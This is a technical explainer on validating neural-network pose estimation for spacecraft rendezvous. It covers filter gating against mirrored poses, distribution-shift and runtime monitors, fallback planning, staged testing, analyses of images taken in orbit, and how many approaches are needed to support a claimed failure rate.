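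Suppose the target turns about one axis at 1.5 degrees per second, and the filter's last estimate of its angle was 37 degrees. Two seconds later, the filter predicts 40 degrees. The standard deviation is 3 degrees for the prediction and 4 degrees for the network's output, so the typical difference between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees. The designers set the filter to reject any output that differs from the prediction by more than three times this amount, or 15 degrees.

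If the network returns 46 degrees, the difference is 6 degrees and the filter accepts the output. It gives the output a weight of 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36, which moves the estimate from 40 to 42.2 degrees. The standard deviation falls from 3 to 2.4 degrees because the filter now has two sources of information. If the network returns the mirrored pose, at 220 degrees, the difference is 180 degrees, or 36 times the typical difference. The filter rejects the output and keeps its prediction of 40 degrees.

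### Why a run of wrong poses can get through

An isolated flip therefore does little harm, but a long run of flips can lead the filter to accept a wrong pose. Each rejection leaves the filter without a measurement, so its uncertainty grows and it accepts larger differences between measurements and its predictions. If its estimate of the target's spin is uncertain by 0.5 degrees per second, its orientation estimate is uncertain by about 60 degrees after two minutes. Three times that is 180 degrees, so the filter could accept the mirrored pose after rejecting it about 60 times in a row.

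Designers can make the software raise an alarm after a few consecutive rejections. This alarm is useful, but it doesn't show whether the network or the prediction is wrong.

The target's motion may not reveal the error either. Suppose the true orientation is R and the network always returns RF, where F is a fixed half-turn about one of the target's own axes. Because F never changes, the wrong orientation turns at the same speed and in the same direction as the true one. A filter that has settled on the wrong pose will accept new poses with the same error, because they match its predictions, and reject a correct pose as an outlier.

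A flip in the first pose estimate of an approach is very dangerous because there is no earlier prediction to check it against, and it can become the reference for all later estimates. At a holding point, ground teams have time to draw the target's 3D model over the image in the estimated pose and look for an antenna or sensor on the wrong side.

### Feeding the network's uncertainty into the filter

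The example above used a fixed uncertainty of 4 degrees for the network, but a network is less accurate in bad light. In *Leveraging neural network uncertainty in adaptive unscented Kalman Filter*, Cassinis, Park and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that adjusts this uncertainty from image to image. The filter takes the keypoints directly instead of a pose from PnP, so it can reject one bad keypoint and use the rest.

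As in Park and D'Amico's pipeline, the spread of each heatmap provides the keypoint's uncertainty. The software then measures how far the keypoint is from its predicted location:

M = √(Δ S⁻¹ Δᵀ)

Δ is the difference in pixels along the two image axes, and S is a matrix describing how large that difference should normally be. The filter rejects the keypoint if M is at least √(−2 ln p), where p is the share of correctly identified keypoints that the designers are willing to reject. For p = 0.01, the limit is about 3.

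On laboratory images, the heatmaps can be much sharper than the network's errors justify. Cassinis and colleagues therefore multiply all the keypoint uncertainties by a number c, which the filter updates continually. If recent keypoints were farther from their predicted locations than expected, c rises and the filter gives the network less weight. The calculation assumes that the errors average to zero, which isn't true if they have a consistent bias. Raising c also makes the filter accept keypoints farther from their predicted locations, which can let in wrong ones.

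The researchers trained the network on rendered SPEED+ images and tested the filter on the two simulated flights in the SHIRT dataset. SHIRT has an image every five seconds, but they used one every 30 seconds to imitate a slow flight computer. The table gives average errors over ten minutes at the end of two orbits, or about 20 images.

| Flight | Images | Position error | Orientation error | Spin error |
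|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant distance | Rendered | 0.13 m | 0.73° | 0.008° per second |
| Constant distance | Laboratory | 0.25 m | 14° | 0.5° per second |
| Spiral | Rendered | 0.02 m | 0.97° | 0.01° per second |
| Spiral | Laboratory | 0.38 m | 9° | 0.3° per second |

Without the factor c, the filter's estimates diverged from the true pose almost immediately on both laboratory flights. Using c prevented this, but the remaining errors are too large for docking. If a docking point is 2 m from the target's centre, an orientation error of 14 degrees can shift its estimated position by 49 cm.

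On the constant-distance flight, the target turned at 1 degree per second, and the filter's estimate of that rate was off by 0.5 degrees per second. If the network stopped producing usable keypoints, the predicted orientation could be wrong by another 30 degrees within a minute. The filter also underestimated its errors during parts of the flights, which Cassinis and colleagues attribute to imperfect tuning. Abort logic that relied on the filter's uncertainty estimate would have reacted too late at those times.

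More accurate networks have appeared since 2023, so these errors don't show what a filter could achieve today. The test also used recorded images, so a wrong estimate could not change where the camera went next. On a real servicer, the thrusters fire based on the estimate, so an error can change the position from which the camera takes the next image.

### Monitoring for distribution shift

A filter can only compare a pose with the expected motion, but a shift monitor can check whether the images or the pose network's outputs have changed since training. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a shift monitor from a second network that predicts which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, its predictions should be right only half the time.

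The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After n guesses, of which s were correct, the score is

M = eˢ / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

Each correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46, and each wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average exactly 1, so random guessing does not raise the score on average. This makes the score a martingale under random guessing, and a theorem limits the probability that it ever reaches 100 to 1%. The monitor raises an alarm at 100, so the 1% limit on false alarms applies to the whole period of use, not to each image. The alarm is delayed because even a perfect run of guesses takes 13 samples to reach 100.

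The researchers tested the monitor on a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers by camera towards a docking pattern. When they added noise to the images, the alarm came after an average of 23.45 time steps. When they moved the robot's starting position by about a metre, it came after an average of 18.20. An earlier martingale method needed 31.9 and 58.3 steps, respectively. Neither method raised an alarm when nothing had changed.

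Separate monitors on the images and the robot's position also help to identify the cause. Noise changes the images but not the robot's path, while a new starting position changes both. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing, sensor noise raised the network's mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor brought it back to 0.175, but general retraining only reduced it to 0.549. Operators of a servicer can't replace its camera in orbit, but they could switch to a spare.

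If a servicer captured one image every two seconds and took one sample from each, a delay of 23 steps would last about 47 seconds. At a closing speed of 5 cm per second, the servicer would move 2.3 m closer to the target in that time. Using the monitor this way would also break its guarantee, which assumes that the order of the samples carries no information. During an approach, the target grows in the image, so a network could easily identify the newer image even if nothing was wrong.

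The method suits repeated operations better, such as successive inspection orbits or approaches by a fleet of servicers. Hindy and colleagues similarly use shift alarms to inform decisions about later runs, but say that a sudden dangerous event needs an immediate fallback.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

When a monitor misses an alarm by accepting a wrong pose, the servicer steers by that pose, which could end in a collision. Rejecting a good pose is a false alarm, which may lose only one measurement but also uses extra fuel and time if it triggers an abort.

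Even a low rate of false alarms can make a monitor unusable if every alarm ends the approach. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each good image, independently of the others. An hour-long approach with 1,800 images would have about 18 false alarms, and the chance of finishing it without one would be about 1 in 70 million. The software therefore has to discard individual rejected outputs and abort only when alarms persist. This makes it slower to react to a real failure, and false alarms that cluster in bad light can still end a good approach.

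Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured both kinds of mistake on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They compared three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is on a normal landing path.
- The image monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail are within the range of the training images.
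- The internal monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those it had for correct answers in training.

The table shows the results on 2,212 rendered images of runways that were not in the training set, as percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
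| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors, but mostly because they rejected 40.8% of the images. They caught errors on 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. Among the outputs they accepted, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The internal monitor was the most selective, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection of the same number of images would have.

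The image monitor was much better than the internal monitor at catching severe corruption. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the image monitor rejected all of them. The internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. However, one medium-strength blur caused errors on 38.6% of images, and the image monitor caught only 6.0%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

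The percentages don't transfer to a pose network, which does a different task and makes different errors, but some of the design lessons do. An aircraft can check its landing path with GPS and inertial sensors because the runway's position is known. A servicer can check its own attitude and the direction of the Sun in a similar way, but it can't determine from these which way a non-cooperative target is facing. An image monitor would need training images that cover the extreme contrasts of orbit, or ordinary shadows would set it off. The internal monitor needs no extra sensor, so it would be the easiest to add. Empty pose sets from conformal prediction and the detectors for altered images could provide similar alarms.

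### Holding, retreating or drifting

An alarm is only useful if the servicer can do something safe without the network. Holding its position gives the network time to recover, but the servicer still needs an estimate of the target's position, and its prediction of that position soon becomes unreliable. Retreating usually makes the servicer less dependent on an accurate pose, but it requires working thrusters and a path that avoids the target's solar panels and antennas.

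The servicer can also follow a path that stays clear of the target without any thrust. The motion model used by Cassinis and colleagues shows how this works. A satellite in a slightly larger orbit takes longer to go round, so it falls behind. If the two orbits differ in size by Δa, measured as the difference in their semi-major axes, the separation along the orbit changes by

3π·Δa ≈ 9.4·Δa

on each orbit. In the SHIRT spiral, the servicer starts 8 m ahead of the target in an orbit 25 cm larger. It therefore gets about 2.4 m closer per orbit, and without thrust the gap along the orbit would close after about 3.4 orbits. If its orbit were 25 cm smaller instead, the gap would grow by the same amount.

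Small speed errors make such a path hard to guarantee close to the target. In the orbit used for SHIRT, a 1 mm/s error in the servicer's speed along its orbit corresponds to a Δa of about 1.9 m, which changes the separation by 18 m per orbit. This is one reason ClearSpace-1's designers cannot guarantee passive safety in the final approach.

### Keeping a fallback available

A fallback that is safe from one position can be dangerous from another. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that lands if its camera system fails, which is safe over a field but not over a busy road. Their controller lets the drone cross the road only if it has found a way for the drone to reach safe ground on one side or the other.

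At each step, the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan. Both must begin with the same command, so the robot can carry it out and still switch to the fallback one step later. The fallback must end in a region where the robot can stay safe without the network, and it must work for every disturbance and network error within set limits. If the controller can't find such a fallback, it has to change the normal plan, for example by slowing down.

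A monitor decides when to switch to the fallback. Sinha and colleagues calibrate it with a form of conformal prediction that uses the moment in each run when the network's error first exceeds its limit. Each run counts once, so the similarity between neighbouring images doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

The method was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test included night, rain and snow. The fallback was to brake. The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have failed.

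The guarantee would be harder to obtain for a servicer. To limit missed alarms to 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 1,000 calibration runs in which the network fails, and only simulation could supply that many. The simulated failures would also have to resemble the ones in orbit.

The aircraft also had an easier fallback, because it can brake using only its speed, which it measures without the network. A servicer can measure its own rotation and acceleration, but without another sensor it must plan its retreat from the last pose it accepted. The safety proof assumes that the network's error stayed within its limit until the alarm. If the filter accepted a mirrored pose 100 seconds before the alarm, the servicer may hit a solar panel as it retreats. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm would end the approach.

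### When a filter on commands gets the wrong position

The run-time assurance in the STARS programme checks thruster commands instead of the pose, and changes any that would be unsafe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this filter enforces 14 limits on motion, power, temperature and the distance to other objects, and an operator can adjust them.

For most of these limits, the software uses control barrier functions, which measure how much margin the spacecraft has before it breaks a limit. The filter then alters the command so that the margin can't fall below zero. Some limits, such as the one on fuel, don't fit this form, so the software switches to a backup controller for those.

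The STARS team found that a neural-network controller trained with the filter in place may come to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalises each intervention. Counting only collisions would not reveal this dependence, so testers should also record how often the filter intervenes.

A wrong pose can affect the limits on distance and closing speed, which depend on the target, but not the limits on power and temperature. Sinha and colleagues point out that existing safety filters assume the state is either known perfectly or estimated with known accuracy.

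Suppose a filter limits the closing speed to 1% of the range per second. If the servicer is 5 m away but the network reports 10 m, the filter allows 10 cm per second instead of 5 cm per second. With DART's navigation data, the same filter would have allowed 1.3 m per second just before the impact, because the software estimated a range of 130 m. The software also estimated that DART was moving away, so the filter would not have intervened.

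Designers can add a margin for a known error. If the range estimate is never off by more than 0.5 m, the filter can treat an estimate of 10 m as 9.5 m. This protects the servicer only while the error stays within that limit. An independent rangefinder would help catch larger range errors, but not a mirrored pose.

### Testing the whole loop in stages

A test of the complete system has to let the pose estimate affect the servicer's motion. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) criticise conventional spacecraft testing because it often uses recorded data, which can't show how each decision changes what happens next. They propose a series of closed-loop tests, with criteria the system must meet before moving on to the next.

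| Stage | What the team tests with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook equations of motion | Poor designs and rare cases, over many cheap runs |
| Detailed simulation | Models checked against spacecraft data | Unexpected interactions, such as actuators reaching their limits |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The flight processor connected to a simulator | Late outputs and their effect on control |
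| Hardware-in-the-loop | The processor with real sensors, actuators and control boards | Faulty connections and imperfect responses to commands |
| Robotic emulation | Robot arms, drones or air bearings that imitate the spacecraft's motion | Sensitivity to real noise, and problems with cameras |
| Flight test | The spacecraft in orbit | Differences between the earlier tests and reality |

If a stage reveals a problem, the team improves the system or the simulator and repeats the earlier tests. In flight, the framework adds run-time assurance and a monitor that checks for signs of trouble inside the network.

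Hobbs and colleagues apply the framework to a neural network that controls a spacecraft's attitude and leave image-processing networks to future work. For a pose network, the simulator would also have to render a new image after every thruster command, in time for the next cycle. Results from the first four stages would then depend on the renderer, unless the team placed a real camera in front of a mock-up. Researchers call the SPEED+ photographs hardware-in-the-loop images, but in this framework a laboratory with robot arms and a mock-up belongs to the robotic emulation stage.

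In that stage, the robot arms would move the camera wherever the simulated thrusters had taken the servicer. The laboratory's scale multiplies the robots' positioning errors. If 1 m in the laboratory stands for 1,000 m in orbit, an error of 1 cm becomes 10 m. With a half-size mock-up like the one in SPEED+, the same error becomes only 2 cm, which makes a realistic test of the last few metres possible.

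The team would also have to introduce faults deliberately, which Hobbs and colleagues suggest for hardware-in-the-loop testing but have not yet done. SAFEXPLAIN used noise and delayed frames. A harder test would replace the network's output with mirrored poses for several minutes, starting with the first image. The team could then measure how long the servicer takes to raise an alarm, how far it moves before the alarm, and whether its retreat still avoids the target.

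## Evidence from images taken in orbit

Images from a mission show the real satellite in sunlight, whereas laboratory photographs show a clean mock-up under lamps. Mission images also reflect any changes to the satellite's surfaces from years in orbit and any effects of launch on the camera. They can also contain problems that nobody thought to simulate.

A team can learn from such a picture without knowing the target's pose. Kisantal and colleagues, for example, compared the distribution of pixel brightness in a picture of Tango in orbit with the distributions in two kinds of rendered image. But measuring a network's error requires the true pose, and there are no motion-capture cameras in orbit to measure it.

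*Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022) notes that few datasets contain real rendezvous images with complete labels. Such datasets can seem more common than they are because researchers often call laboratory photographs "real images", as the makers of SPEED did.

Slow radio links are one reason for the shortage. *Developing a Computer Vision System for Autonomous Satellite Maneuvering* (Harris, 2023), a presentation by the company Scout Space, describes 9.6-kilobaud connections as very common. At 9,600 bits per second, one uncompressed greyscale picture of 752 by 580 pixels takes about six minutes to send. Sending the 1,800 images from an hour-long approach would take more than seven days of continuous transmission.

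### Where the reference pose comes from

Engineers can get a reference pose from another sensor, from navigation data, or by fitting the target's 3D model to the picture by hand. Each method has its own error, and a test measures only the difference between the network's estimate and the reference. If the two errors are independent, their typical (root-mean-square) sizes combine as

measured² = network² + reference²

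A network with a typical error of 2 degrees will appear to have an error of 3.6 degrees if the reference is off by 3 degrees.

A lidar is a good source of reference poses because it doesn't depend on sunlight. But the team has to know the lidar's exact position and angle relative to the camera. If the angle is wrong by 1 degree, the target's position at 10 m shifts by 17 cm. The lidar and camera clocks also have to agree. If the target turns at 1.5 degrees per second, a timing error of half a second adds 0.75 degrees of error to the reference orientation.

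The best-known images taken in orbit come from PRISMA, a mission by the Swedish company OHB Sweden in which one satellite, Mango, photographed another, Tango. The satellites' navigation data provided the reference positions and orientations for these images. *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sharma, Beierle and D'Amico, 2018) gives the accuracy of each measurement. GPS data, processed on the ground, gave the satellites' relative position to about 2 cm. A star tracker measured Mango's orientation to about 0.1 degrees, but Tango had only sun sensors and magnetometers, which measured its orientation to about 3 degrees.

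The error in the relative orientation is therefore also about 3 degrees, nearly all of it from Tango. This makes the reference accurate enough to reveal a flip, but not to check whether a network meets a 1-degree requirement. The reference exists only because Tango was a working satellite that measured its own orientation and sent the results to the ground, which a dead satellite can't do.

Fitting the 3D model by hand does not require a cooperative target, but its result can contain the same errors as the network's. For example, if both methods use a focal length that is 1% too large, both poses will put the target 1% too far away, and comparing them will not reveal this error.

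### What the PRISMA pictures have shown

Researchers at Stanford have built tests around 25 of the PRISMA images since 2018. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues took the 25 poses from the flight data and rendered a new image for each, so their results measure performance on synthetic images rather than real flight images.

The best network, which chose among 3,000 preset poses, still did much worse on the rendered imitations of the flight images than on its ordinary rendered test images. Its mean orientation error rose from 11.9 to 30.8 degrees, and its position error rose from 0.12 to 1.12 m. The same software rendered both sets, so the appearance of real images can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the training images showed the target at a fixed grid of distances and orientations, and the flight poses fell between the grid points.

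The network's confidence was only slightly useful for identifying accurate estimates. On 17 of the 25 images, the network assigned its first choice more than twice the probability of its second, yet the mean error on those images was 14.4 degrees and the largest was 38.3 degrees. A conventional program that matched edges to the 3D model was confident on only five images, but its mean error on them was 2.8 degrees.

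A year later, Park, Sharma and D'Amico (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning-Based Pose Estimation of Noncooperative Spacecraft*, tested networks on the real images. They rendered 12,000 training images using the parameters of Mango's camera, and made a second version of each with a random artistic texture on Tango's surface. They also gave the networks images cropped perfectly around Tango.

The better of their two designs had an average pose score of 1.39 on the flight pictures after training without the random textures, and 0.94 after training with them. If the 0.94 came entirely from orientation error, the mean error would be 54 degrees. In a related experiment, one of their networks scored 0.06 on SPEED's rendered test images and 0.40 on its laboratory photographs.

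The scores on the flight images also varied widely from one round of training to the next. The best score during training averaged 0.51, but the researchers could identify when it occurred only by testing on the flight images, and a mission team has to choose a version of the network before it has any such images.

SPNv2, a later Stanford network, reduced the orientation error on the flight pictures to 5.2 degrees, compared with 6.5 degrees on lightbox photographs. Its position error, however, was 1.57 m in flight and only 0.18 m on lightbox. A larger version of SPNv2 had an orientation error of 9.0 degrees in flight, but its position error was within a centimetre of the smaller version's. Such a close match is unlikely to be chance, so the position errors may come from something the two networks had in common, such as the camera calibration, the reference positions, or one picture on which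 both had very large errors.

By 2024, Park and D'Amico had reported a mean orientation error of 1.78 degrees on these pictures for a small version of SPNv3, averaged over three training runs. This is less than the 3-degree error of Tango's own sensors, so the labels must be more accurate than the sensor figure suggests. The sensors may have performed unusually well when Mango took the pictures, or somebody may have refined the labels by fitting the 3D model, in which case the labels and the network could share some errors.

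The 2024 comparisons include only orientation errors for the images taken in orbit. They also used perfect crops, so they leave SPNv2's large position errors unresolved.

### Did laboratory accuracy predict flight accuracy?

Park and D'Amico trained 31 network designs in the same way on rendered images, then tested them on both the SPEED+ photographs and the flight pictures. The table gives the mean orientation errors of five of the designs.

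| Network design | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Flight pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 3.65° | 5.19° | 1.99° |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 4.24° | 6.10° | 4.55° |
| HRFormer-S | 6.77° | 10.60° | 37.88° |
| MobileViTv2-150 | 7.85° | 10.19° | 1.88° |
| HRNet-W18-S | 14.68° | 26.13° | 22.68° |

MobileViTv2-150 did best in flight but came 22nd out of 31 designs on lightbox. EfficientNetV2-S came third on lightbox and 21st in flight. Across all 31 designs, the rank correlation with the flight results is about 0.43 for lightbox and 0.45 for sunlamp, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Choosing a network by laboratory accuracy would have been better than choosing at random, but not reliable.

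Part of the disagreement is noise, because in a set of 25 pictures, one estimate that is wrong by 180 degrees adds 7.2 degrees to the mean. Park and D'Amico trained one small transformer three times with different random starting values, and the mean errors had a standard deviation of 0.14 degrees on lightbox and 3.08 degrees on the flight pictures. Retraining the 31 designs would probably change the ranking of some of them.

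The effect of style augmentation, which randomly repaints training images, is harder to attribute to chance in training. Adding it to the basic augmentation reduced a small network's error from 6.49 to 6.16 degrees on lightbox, from 13.18 to 9.80 degrees on sunlamp, and from 36.45 to 2.40 degrees on the flight images. These are averages over three training runs, and the difference on the flight images is far larger than the variation between runs. The lightbox results alone would have made the two versions seem almost equally good.

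Even so, an average error of 36 degrees could come from half-turn flips in just five of the 25 pictures. Park and D'Amico say the result has little statistical significance.

Tests on laboratory photographs did identify the networks that were completely unfit. Without pretraining on ordinary photographs, the small transformer had an error of 41.6 degrees on lightbox and 39.4 degrees on the flight pictures. Of the 31 designs, 21 had smaller errors on the flight pictures than on lightbox. These flight pictures may be easier than orbital images in general, because 25 pictures can include only a few combinations of viewpoint and lighting.

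### The rover released by Hayabusa2

The Japanese probe Hayabusa2 provided a test with a different target, a small rover called MINERVA-II2 that it released near the asteroid Ryugu in October 2019. The rover had already developed technical problems, so the mission team used it as an object to track. A wide-angle camera photographed it every three seconds as it drifted away.

In *A Monocular Pose Estimation Case Study*, Price and Yoshida ran a keypoint network on these pictures on the ground. The pictures had many saturated pixels, vertical streaks and bright specks. The researchers rendered 10,000 training images and added imitations of these faults. They also estimated the direction of the sunlight by comparing renderings with the real pictures, so they designed the training images with knowledge of the test pictures.

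The rover is an eight-sided prism with nearly identical faces, and the network could not distinguish the corners. Price and Yoshida therefore had it mark all the corners in a single heatmap, without identifying each one, and matched the corners to the 3D model by hand. This left 16 possible orientations for each picture, because the prism looks the same in all of them.

The study gives no orientation error because no independent measurement of the rover's orientation exists. Its reference for the release speed comes from Japan's space agency, JAXA, which later observed the rover orbiting the asteroid, calculated its path backwards and obtained 0.1924 m per second. The network's positions from 10 to 12 pictures gave 0.1934 m per second, about 0.5% higher. A simpler method, which used the rover's known size and 19 pictures, gave 0.1908 m per second.

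This agreement is good evidence about the scale of the range estimates, because ranges that were all 5% too long would have made the speed 5% too high. It is weaker evidence about any single estimate, because fitting a straight line through the positions averages out their random errors, and the same 10 cm error in every picture would not change the speed. The two methods also gave directions of travel that differed by about 3 degrees, because the network estimated one sideways component of the motion at 31 mm per second and the simpler method estimated it at 20 mm per second.

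Longer training on rendered images eventually made the network worse on real ones. The researchers compared networks trained for 1 to 50 passes through the data. On one picture, the network with the least training found 11 corners, two of them apparently wrong, while the one with the most training found only five, all apparently right. As with the PRISMA pictures, the developers needed real images to tell when training should have stopped.

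### Networks on board a spacecraft

All the PRISMA and Hayabusa2 results come from networks that ran on the ground after the images arrived. This tests accuracy on real images, but not whether the network runs fast enough on a flight computer or works correctly under radiation. A network can also run on board without affecting the thrusters, or it can supply the pose estimates used to steer the servicer.

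Scout Space's presentation comes closest to describing on-board use. According to Harris, the company's development process ends with the network's output going to the pose filters of the spacecraft's navigation system. Scout's SV-50 camera system took pictures aboard the spacecraft Tenzing, and the company used them to measure noise and lens properties. Harris also announced a demonstration of SV-50 estimating poses in real time and said three Scout systems would fly in 2024.

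These are a company's statements about its own product, and the presentation gives no pose errors from flight. It gives errors only from the 2021 competition, where Scout came 16th on lightbox and 14th on sunlamp, with mean orientation errors of about 48 and 62 degrees respectively.

Park and D'Amico call SPNv3 "flight-ready" because it is accurate on laboratory images and runs fast enough on a small graphics processor. They mention a related processor that has already flown in low orbit, but that flight is evidence about the processor, not about a pose network running on it.

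None of these works documents a pose network being used to steer a spacecraft. An inspection, servicing or debris-removal mission may still have used one by late 2026, because an operator can use a network without publishing how it performed.

### Shadow operation

A servicer can collect flight evidence about a network without relying on it by running it in shadow mode. The servicer steers using poses from another sensor, such as a lidar. Meanwhile, the network estimates the pose from the camera's images on the flight computer, but the software only records the result. Engineers later compare the network's estimates with the other sensor's.

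The records would include several things that archived pictures cannot provide:

- The time stamps show how long each estimate took. On the 2022 small-satellite mission that Park and D'Amico use as a reference, image processing often took longer than one cycle of the navigation filter.
- A complete sequence shows whether flips come singly or in long runs.
- The monitor's alarms, compared with the network's actual errors, show how many failures it would have missed.

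Because radio links are slow, the servicer can send only some of its images to Earth. If it sends only those on which the monitor raised an alarm, engineers will never see the failures the monitor missed. It should also send images on which the network and lidar estimates disagree, and a random sample of the rest, because the two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

Shadow operation can't show what would happen if the network were in control. Suppose the network overestimates the range by 1 m. If the servicer is navigating by lidar, it still stops in the right place, and the next image shows the target at a normal distance. If it were navigating by the network's estimates, it would move too close, part of the target might leave the frame, and the next estimate could be worse. Engineers can study this on the ground by feeding the recorded errors into a closed-loop simulation, but a renderer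 or a laboratory would again have to supply the images from the wrong positions.

### How many approaches a failure rate requires

The table applies the 95% confidence rule used for the SPEED+ photographs to whole approaches.

| Claimed failure rate | Approaches needed with no failures | Approaches needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

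A fleet that made ten approaches a year would need about three years without a failure to support the first claim, 30 years for the second and 300 for the third. One successful approach is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and ten successes in a row are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

The thousands of similar images from each approach don't make up for this. A standard formula gives the number of independent images that m images from one approach are worth:

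m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between failures on two images from the same approach. It is 0 if a failure on one image does not change the probability of failure on another, and 1 if the network either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,800 images from an hour-long approach provide about as much evidence as ten independent images. Taking pictures ten times as often would give 18,000 images but almost no additional evidence.

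The same applies to the PRISMA pictures. EfficientNet-B6's small mean error and small spread of errors imply that it had no flips on them. If the 25 pictures were independent, its true flip rate could still be as high as 11%. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about seven independent pictures, and the upper limit on the flip rate would rise to 35%.

Separate approaches can also have a lot in common. If one servicer approaches the same satellite ten times, a scratch on its lens or a bent antenna on the target affects all ten. Those approaches are good evidence about an eleventh, but much weaker evidence about an approach to a different target. Running the same network in shadow on several servicers, with different targets and cameras, would produce more varied evidence, and sooner.
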